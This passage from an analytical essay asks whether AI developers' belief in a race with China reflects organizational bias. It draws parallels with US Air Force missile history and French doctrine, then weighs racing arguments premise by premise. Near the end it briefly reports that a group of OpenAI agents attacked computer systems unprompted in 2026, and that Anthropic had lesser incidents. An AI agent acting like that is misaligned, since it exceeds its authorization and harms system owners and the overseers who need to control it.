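France's defeat in 1940 also doesn't prove that the officers' beliefs were biased, because an army can lose with a reasonable doctrine. Posen treats their doctrine as a great failure, but Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, criticizes Kier for blaming French and British doctrine for the defeat and argues that the two countries carried out their doctrines badly.

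### An air force that preferred its bombers

Military organizations do not always want the newest offensive weapon as soon as possible. Many US Air Force leaders preferred to spend money on bombers rather than rush to build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead above the atmosphere and drops it on a target thousands of miles away.

General Curtis LeMay ran Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, from 1948 to 1957. In that time the command grew from about 52,000 people and 837 aircraft to more than 224,000 people and 2,711 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013) reports that he ranked missiles last among his command's funding priorities. He said that the Atlas, the first American ICBM, would become reliable only after long experience in the field, which his own priorities would have denied it. He compared its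 one-megaton warhead to a firecracker, and he told Congress in 1956 that a well-trained bomber force would get through any defense.

Other officers had careers to protect. High rank required pilot training and command of flying units, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*, and missiles, which the Air Force called "pilotless aircraft," threatened to make pilots' skills less valuable. Much of the pressure to build missiles came from outside the Air Force. *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, a thesis by Bair, an Air Force major, finds that the initial push did not come through military channels and suggests that one reason was competition with bombers for missions and resources.

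In 1953 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planning body, agreed to a schedule that would make the Atlas intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) operational by 1965. A committee of outside experts under the mathematician John von Neumann then concluded that the country could have an ICBM within six years if the Air Force committed enough people and money. The first three Atlas missiles were in place by September 1959. The Air Staff's schedule assumed less money, so misjudgment does not explain the whole difference between 1965 and 1959.

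General Thomas White, then the service's second-ranking officer, had meanwhile moved the ICBM to the top of the research list in May 1954, over LeMay's objections. LeMay responded by maneuvering his protégé Thomas Power into command of the research organization. White got around Power by creating a separate missile division with its own funds and contracting authority. White had spent much of his career as an attaché and was a poor pilot, so he had less personal stake in bombers. He remembered telling his staff that the missile buildup was "not good for the traditional Air Force" but that the country needed it.

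The historian Christopher Gainor thinks this story is unfair to the Air Force, at least before 1954. In *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), he blames the delay mainly on technology. The early atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective only within about half a mile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, so a missile would have had to be enormous and very accurate. Thermonuclear bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, largely solved both problems because they were far more powerful and soon much lighter.

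Gainor also compares the American program with the Soviet one. The Soviet government gave its ballistic missiles to the artillery, which had no pilots to protect, yet it also did not approve an ICBM until 1954. This is good evidence that attachment to bombers was not the main cause of the American delay. It isn't conclusive, because the Soviets went ahead without knowing that lightweight thermonuclear bombs were possible, so the lighter bomb can't have been strictly necessary to start an ICBM program. But their rocket, built for a much heavier load, proved an impractical weapon, which suggests that waiting had some merit.

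The evidence of bias is stronger after 1954, when the lighter bomb had removed the main technical objection to missiles. LeMay wrote in 1955 that the Air Force should cut missile programs to pay for bombers. In 1957 a board of senior officers reported that most of the service's leaders lacked interest in missiles and did not understand them. Yet Gainor notes that LeMay changed his mind years later, when the newer Minuteman missile proved a better weapon than Atlas.

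Interests also conflicted within the Air Force, where pilots had a reason to resist missiles but the service as a whole had a reason to keep anyone else from getting them. The Army and Navy were working on their own missiles, and the National Park Service history says the Air Force overcame its reluctance and signed the 1951 Atlas contract rather than fall behind.

### Officers who advised against fighting

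Another objection is that soldiers are often less eager than civilians to use force. The standard work, Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, examines twenty American decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate. *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989) looks at cases from 1973 on and finds that the military was neither the most warlike nor the most powerful of the president's advisers. Responsible Statecraft (2023) cites a Washington Post report that people in the Biden administration considered the Pentagon more cautious than the White House or the State Department about sending advanced weapons to Ukraine.

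All of this is consistent with Van Evera, who never claimed that armies want war, but it counts against the idea that an official's department determines how aggressive they are. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, tested that idea on 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War. State Department officials talked more about the adversary's politics than officials from other departments did, and they expressed more uncertainty, because politics is harder to observe than tanks. But they were as likely as Defense Department officials to recommend military action.

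Presidents choose their advisers and watch them closely during a crisis, so departmental bias should be weakest then. Few people check a threat estimate as carefully when it supports next year's budget. Officers' caution may also depend on who is in charge. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts than states under civilian control, possibly because civilians can punish officers for failed military ventures. If so, American officers are cautious partly because civilians control them, and the same caution should not be expected from an organization that answers to nobody.

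### When interests are likely to bias a belief

These objections leave a more modest theory than "armies prefer to attack." An organization's interests are most likely to bias its beliefs when the evidence is ambiguous, when something threatens its autonomy, and when outsiders know too little to correct it.

Ambiguity lets people reach the convenient conclusion without saying anything plainly false. In 1950 a careful engineer and a jealous bomber pilot could both have argued for waiting to build missiles. A threat to autonomy gives people a stronger motive to reach that conclusion, as it did for French officers after the Dreyfus affair. The conclusion is also harder to challenge when outsiders know little about the subject. German ministers could not check Schlieffen's reasoning, but von Neumann's committee knew enough physics and engineering to dispute the Air Staff's schedule.

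Which belief is convenient for an organization depends on what it already has and what it fears losing, so it need not be the aggressive or fast one. LeMay already had the bombers, so a new weapon was a threat to him. A frontier developer might gain from urgency if it is trying to avoid regulation, or from caution if strict rules would burden its smaller competitors more. A company's preference for speed or caution therefore doesn't by itself show whether it is biased.

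Conditions in AI favor bias. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how much a lead would be worth, governments are considering new rules, and developers know more about their unreleased models than officials do. These conditions are a reason to look for bias in the belief that AI must be built fast, but they aren't evidence that the belief is biased.

### Four tests

The first test is whether the belief outruns the evidence that people had at the time. The rigged German war game of 1912 is a clear case. Suppose a developer has made ten forecasts of Chinese progress, and eight turned out too high. If its errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, eight or more would be too high only about 5 percent of the time. Real forecasts aren't independent, since one surprise can spoil several at once, so this record would be grounds for suspicion but not proof. Errors in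 both directions would count against bias. So would lowering an estimate of the rival when the evidence changed, if the higher estimate was useful to the developer. The test is weakest when the evidence is thin, because almost any belief can then seem reasonable.

The second test is whether organizations with the same evidence but different interests reach different conclusions. The armed services did so in their quarrel over the missile gap, as did White and LeMay, on a smaller scale, within a single service. For AI, one could compare a developer's view of China with that of an intelligence agency or a university group that has seen the same material and would gain nothing from a race. Agreement between people with opposed interests would count against bias, as the similar American and Soviet missile timetables do. But the evidence has to be the same. Schub's diplomats were less certain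 than their colleagues because they studied a harder subject, and someone who overlooked this might have attributed the difference to interests instead of information.

The third test is whether people keep their conclusion after dropping the reason they gave for it. LeMay offered several objections to missiles, including their reliability and the size of their warheads, and always concluded that bombers should come first. A sound policy may have several reasons behind it, but it is suspicious when a new reason appears each time an old one fails. To apply the test to a developer, one can ask in advance what it would do if China fell several years behind or accepted limits that outsiders could verify. If the developer would build just as fast, fear of China is not why it is building fast. If it said it would slow down, and did so when the time came, that would be strong evidence against bias.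 LeMay's eventual acceptance of Minuteman counts in his favor in the same way, although it came late.

The fourth test is whether people express the belief more loudly when something threatens the organization's autonomy. The French revival of the all-out offensive after the Dreyfus affair fits this pattern, but growing fear of Germany could also explain it. The test works best when the threat to autonomy and the foreign threat come at different times. If a company's warnings about China multiply when a legislature takes up a licensing bill, without any news from China to explain the increase, that suggests bias. Warnings that followed Chinese model releases and chip production instead, and stayed at the same level when a bill was introduced or defeated, would count against bias. The French army between the wars passes this test, since it lost the long service its predecessors had fought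 for and did not respond with a new campaign for the offensive.

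## The argument for racing, premise by premise

Whether the belief that AI must be built fast outruns the evidence depends on which part of it one checks, because it combines several claims and some have much better support than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known case for racing in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended many of the same claims in essays and interviews, although in 2026 he came to favor pacing. Their argument has five premises:

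1. Advanced AI may give whoever has it first a decisive advantage.
2. A capable rival is racing to build it, or soon will be.
3. The rival's victory would be far worse than one's own.
4. A lead buys time to make the technology safe.
5. If one side holds back, the technology arrives anyway and only the winner changes.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes the AI he has in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work for days or weeks on its own. He thought such AI could be one or two years away.

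Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is in no country's interest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals the most capable people in every cognitive field. They say a country is racing when it makes its decisions about AI mainly in order to reach AGI first. A country can therefore have a large and ambitious AI industry without racing.

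### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, producing a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years ahead in AI could then be decades ahead in weapons. He thinks such a country could probably find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire, and that a lead of a few months might be enough.

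The argument is weakest where it moves from inventing weapons to having them. The coalition that fought Iraq used tanks and aircraft that factories had already built in large numbers, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would run the factories too, or that hacking and small drones could defeat an enemy without much manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. They add that slow progress in robotics could hold back weapons production, though this objection weakens as robots improve.

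They also argue that a small lead may not be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Getting 15 levels ahead would be difficult, because followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's models. Observers generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a common five-point scale, where 5 means being able to resist the best-resourced states. A country that saw its rival getting far ahead might also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers.

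The best reply is that AI could speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this speedup had started across the industry and that progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. If so, long leads are more plausible than they were when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote. But they point out that very fast progress also makes the leading country more likely to lose control of its own AI, which would leave it with no advantage.

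The premise also creates a problem for people who rely on it, because if a short lead could disarm a nuclear power, that power has a reason to attack before the lead is complete. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise this danger in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) and call a race to superintelligence self-defeating. A more decisive lead would give a country more reason to want it and its rival more reason to attack first. Some German leaders felt a similar pressure in 1914, when they expected Russia to outgrow Germany within a few years. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

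Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It describes a continuing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Its best evidence is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used it to break into foreign networks. That advantage would be real, but it would last only until rivals caught up or defenders fixed the bugs. The Firefox case shows that defenders can benefit from the same model.

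### What China is trying to do

Aschenbrenner's second premise was a forecast. In 2024 he did not claim that China was racing, but wrote about what would follow "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI." He expected the same advances to alert both Washington and Beijing. Two and a half years later, it is possible to start checking that forecast.

China wants to be strong in AI. Anthropic describes tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, military strategists who hope AI will help them overtake the American forces, and the use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese companies also try hard to get American technology. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted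 American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which current export law does not prevent.

Not all of this bears on a race to superintelligence. China launched its main chip industry programs years before the American export controls. Its AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. Anthropic counts such adoption as one front of the competition, but a government could pursue it with models a year behind the best. A country determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate its scarce chips on a few enormous projects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, found no support for this in public statements or in the public evidence on investment and the concentration of resources.

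Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that nobody was truly racing in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers were publishing their models for anyone to download. Chinese developers have since become less open and, according to Anthropic, now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. This is weak evidence of a state race, because they may only want to make money from the models, as American companies do, but it is a change in the direction Aschenbrenner predicted. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

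Chinese executives have said openly that they want to keep up. Anthropic reports that leaders of top laboratories worry about falling further behind because they lack computing power, and that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge." These people also want to buy chips, so their statements deserve some of the same skepticism as an American developer's warnings about China.

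In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. It described a much larger gap in computing power. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei would produce 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to another, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls.

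If these figures are roughly right, Aschenbrenner misjudged what would hold China back. He expected electricity to limit the largest training projects more than chips would, and thought China might outbuild the United States. Anthropic describes a country with abundant cheap energy and too few chips. Aschenbrenner was more accurate about copying. He predicted that China would steal key algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

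The second premise is therefore sound if it means that the United States has a capable rival that is close behind and badly wants to keep up. It is much less certain that the Chinese government has made it a goal to reach superintelligence first.

### How bad would a rival's victory be?

In January 2026, Amodei wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Dictators have always needed police, soldiers and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that dependence, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities. Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines a robotic police force loyal to one leader, near-perfect lie detection and no prospect of a coup, which could make a dictatorship permanent for the first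 time.

The Chinese government's treatment of its own citizens is the best-documented part of the argument. It is harder to predict what the government would do to other countries with a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know its intentions and that it might leave others alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated."

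An American victory might go badly too. Rendall and colleagues, citing Katzke and Futerman, note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Amodei himself lists AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. The premise also has little force when the race is between American companies. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it could matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved.

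A Chinese victory could be very bad without being bad enough to justify racing, which raises the risk of a catastrophe in which nobody wins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values winning at 100, a rival's win at 40, and a catastrophe such as human extinction at 0. Racing carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise a 60 percent chance of winning. Holding back carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise a 30 percent chance of winning.

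Racing is then worth 0.70 × (0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 40) = 53.2, and holding back is worth 0.85 × (0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 40) = 49.3, so the country should race. But if a rival's win is worth 60 instead of 40, holding back is worth more.

| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning otherwise | Worth if a rival's win is 40 | Worth if a rival's win is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 60% | 53.2 | 58.8 |
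| Hold back | 15% | 30% | 49.3 | 61.2 |

The two choices are equally good when a rival's win is worth about 52. A value of 50 means the country considers a rival's victory as good as a coin flip between its own victory and extinction. At these odds, Americans who would clearly rather live in a world led by China than take that coin flip should want their country to hold back. Taken literally, Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead implies a value near 0.

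Nobody can measure this value in advance, since it depends partly on how a Chinese government with unprecedented power would behave and partly on how much one would mind. Small changes in the other numbers can also change which choice is better. If a rival's win is worth 40, racing stops being the better choice once its risk of catastrophe rises from 30 to just over 35 percent, or once the chance of winning while holding back rises from 30 to about 38 percent. Informed people's estimates differ by more than that. When Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence at 10 percent or more.

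This leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. A planner who already wanted to race could justify it by choosing a slightly lower value for the rival's win, without lying or ignoring the danger of extinction.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence could escape human control, and he sees this as another reason to be ahead. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country with a two-month lead would have no such margin. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, Amodei worried that two evenly matched countries would each find it rational to keep advancing AI.

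A country can lengthen its lead by hurrying or by slowing its rival. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by keeping chips from China and stopping distillation. Those measures may anger China, but unlike hurrying, they don't reduce the time available for safety research in the United States.

To explain the risk of racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle the most capable AI it has built. Safety research raises the level of capability it can handle, and testing shows when its AI is about to exceed that level. Knowing this is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race may be unable to.

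Racing also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of models. If a generation lasts a year at normal speed and six months in a race, a country that races through four generations loses two years of potential safety research on them. If it then uses its lead to stop for six months, it gets a quarter of that time back.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, so slowing down would delay their work too. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when studying the risks of advanced AI on the models that existed then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the reply is much weaker now than it was in 2023. It was also never complete, because some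 dangers have no purely technical solution. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, better models would not by themselves produce an agreement that kept the loser of a race from starting a war, and legislatures take time to pass laws however capable the models are.

Anthropic did something like using a lead for safety when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But restricting access to a finished model is easier than delaying the next one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would use a lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would neither attack before the United States had won nor refuse its terms afterwards.

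Competition among American companies makes it still harder to use a national lead for safety work. A developer that is two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory may be only slightly ahead of the next American one, and could lose that smaller lead by stopping for six months to work on safety. A law that bound all American developers would solve this, but many supporters of racing oppose such regulation.

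### What restraint would change

Early in 2026 Amodei still argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

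They then cut the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1, because racing is dangerous, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but the revised payoffs still favor racing. If the rival holds back, both choices are worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing.

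Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than losing. A race between both countries could then be worth less than 0, and holding back would be the better response even to a rival that raced. Otherwise, their case depends on a country's influence over its rival. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think no rival is certain to race and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so.

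China's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that such influence may be hard to achieve. Amodei proposed a slowdown, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'*, 2026). A newspaper editorial is not government policy, but Beijing seems unlikely to see an offer to slow down as restraint if it comes with an effort to hold China back.

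Grace disagrees with the premise more directly. In *Time* she compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that the ice may break if anyone sprints, that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. A person who holds back affects both who arrives first and how likely the ice is to break, because one fewer runner puts less strain on it.

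In the invented numbers above, one country can halve the risk of catastrophe, from 30 to 15 percent, by holding back. If restraint affected only who won, the risk would stay at 30 percent and holding back would be worth 40.6, far below the 53.2 for racing. Racing would then be the better choice whenever a country preferred its own victory to its rival's. So the argument for racing depends on one side's restraint having little effect on the total danger, and a substantial effect would support holding back.

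Anthropic's own account of China suggests that Chinese laboratories could slow substantially if American developers slowed down. If they keep up partly by copying American models, they would have less to copy. They have talented researchers and would not stop, but they would be short of both chips and American models to copy. The claim that China depends on American models to stay close is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would go just as fast without new ones.

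Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring that racing is good for people from the fact that they are racing. In Grace's analogy, several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get theirs in first, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside by watching its neighbors pull harder. The analogy shows why pointing to a Chinese AI program cannot settle whether the United States should race, though it doesn't prove that racing is a mistake.

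Aschenbrenner considers a treaty as an alternative to racing and calls it fanciful. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a small violation could give one side that lead, and neither side would trust the other to comply. This objection is serious, but it depends on the claim that such a short lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that verification and penalties for cheating can secure compliance, but they admit that there are few concrete proposals for effective penalties.

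Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the plan, each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that neared superintelligence, by covert sabotage, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing. The powers would hold back out of fear, so they would not need to trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but would not last, since better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centers. And if projects became resistant to hacking, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and a mistaken strike on a data center could start a nuclear war. But a race could also end in nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous.

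Countries could cooperate on safety without limiting anyone's progress. No government gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

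### The careful developer at the frontier

Developers have their own version of the argument, in which the rival is a less careful company. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." A developer with the best models can study their dangers directly and has more influence over legislators and the rest of the industry than one that has fallen behind.

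This could be true, but it depends on the developer being more careful than its competitors, and any developer can believe that about itself. Grace's sprinter on the ice reasons the same way. If three companies each think they are the most careful and speed up to stay ahead of the other two, at least two of them are wrong and all three are going faster. Amodei gives evidence that being careful is hard. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and he acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

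The argument also depends on competitors copying the developer's safety measures more than its speed. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not other companies do the same, and their response will help test this premise. The case for a race to the top becomes stronger if competitors follow without a law forcing them to, and weaker if they copy Anthropic's products but not its commitment to evaluators.

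This belief is unusually convenient for a company because it implies that being responsible requires having one of the best products on the market. But Amodei has also drawn an inconvenient conclusion and asked for limits on how fast the companies advance.

### Which premises outrun the evidence

The claims about China's capabilities fit the evidence available in 2026 well. China has strong laboratories some months behind the American ones, and its government already uses technology for repression on a large scale. There is also good reason to think that early access to a frontier model is valuable in espionage and probably in war.

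The claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive goes well beyond this evidence. Nobody has seen a country use a lead in AI to control a nuclear-armed rival. Faster progress since the summer of 2026 makes a large lead more likely, but it does not show that the leader could disarm anyone. But when the evidence is this thin, a claim that goes beyond it is only weak grounds for suspecting bias.

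Aschenbrenner's view of China's intentions was reasonable as a forecast in 2024, but politicians go beyond the evidence when they present it as an established fact that China is racing to superintelligence. The claim that a lead improves safety is true of a leader that is willing and able to give up some of its lead for safety, but the United States has so far shown little sign of being such a leader. The claim that restraint changes only who wins the race is the weakest of the five, because it conflicts with what Anthropic, a strong supporter of an American lead, reports about Chinese dependence on American chips and models.

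The better-supported claims justify guarding American models against theft, watching China closely and staying competitive with it. The case for taking greater risks with safety to move faster also depends on the less certain claims.

Critics can also claim more than the evidence supports. Those who say flatly that China isn't racing rely mostly on public statements and visible spending, which a government racing in secret would try to make look ordinary.

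## What AI developers gain when others believe in a race

A frontier developer can gain from the belief in an AI race with China, whether or not China is racing. The people who need to hold that belief are the legislators who write the developer's rules, the officials who approve its data centers and the investors who pay for its chips. Armies before 1914 similarly needed ministers and voters to believe in offensive strategy. The developer stands to gain much the same things as those armies did: freedom from interference, resources, prestige and a plan it already knows how to carry out.

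### How the race story reached Washington

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces the history of the story of a race with China from 2017 to 2025. It covers what technology companies told Washington about China and which policies the companies used the story to promote. Liu retells much of this history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

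In 2017, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project," a reference to the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch," though this is only that official's judgment of Altman's motives.

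In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" with different rules. Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Courting China and later warning about Chinese competition each suited Facebook at the time, though China's publication of its AI plan in 2017 may also help explain the change.

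Military suppliers used the same warning to sell to the government. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Under President Biden, the idea of an AI race served mostly as an argument for restricting China. Officials increasingly worried that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently, and in October 2022 the administration sharply limited China's access to advanced chips. In 2024, Amodei argued for an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly while keeping those chips from their rivals.

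President Trump kept the idea of an AI race but reversed much of Biden's AI policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies." On Trump's second day in office, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War."

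The race served as a reason to restrict chip exports under one president and to promote exports of American technology under the next. An argument that supports such different policies gives little guidance about which is right, but it is more clearly useful to lobbyists. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

The study also finds that the story of a race misrepresents much of what China is doing and makes cooperation harder. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening of the American AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance," had weakened the position of people in China who wanted safety rules.

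These examples show that companies have repeatedly used the story in their own interest, but not how often they do so, because a history built from examples leaves out the times they didn't mention China. The examples also don't show that companies invented the story, since a company can profit from an idea that officials already held. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, writing in St. Antony's International Review, find that government actors and policy commentators largely shaped the related idea of an "AI cold war."

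Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

### Freedom from regulation

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing the bill, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because of the warning.

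The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, made a similar case against state laws in 2025. It bought advertisements about the race on Facebook and television, and its chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would give China a chance to surge ahead. The group could be right that many different rules slow companies down, but that is a reason for one national law at least as much as for no law, and it has no bearing on how strict a national law should be.

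Companies and investors also spend on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million before the 2026 midterm elections to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority." Meta launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support sympathetic candidates for state office.

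This is the closest parallel to the French officers who tied the offensive to long military service. In both cases an organization disliked a specific rule and could publicly justify opposing it by pointing to a foreign danger. But the developers' argument can be sound. If a rule delayed every American release by two years while Chinese companies carried on, the United States would plausibly lose its lead. It is much less clear that a few weeks of safety testing would have that effect, since the best American models are at least several months ahead.

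### Money, electricity and data

In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI cites the race with China as a reason to build data centers faster, have the government use more AI and relax copyright limits on what developers can use for training. By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal.

Some of these links are stronger than others. A shortage of data centers would limit how many large models American companies could train. Paying authors for the use of their books would cost developers money, but it is harder to see how that would decide a contest between states. OpenAI could answer that Chinese developers may train on the same books for free. If they do, the size of the cost matters, and a company that would have to pay it has a reason to give a high estimate.

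The published plan called for faster approval of AI infrastructure, fewer regulatory barriers and more government purchases of AI. Developers got much of what they wanted, although several administration officials were former technology investors who probably needed little persuasion.

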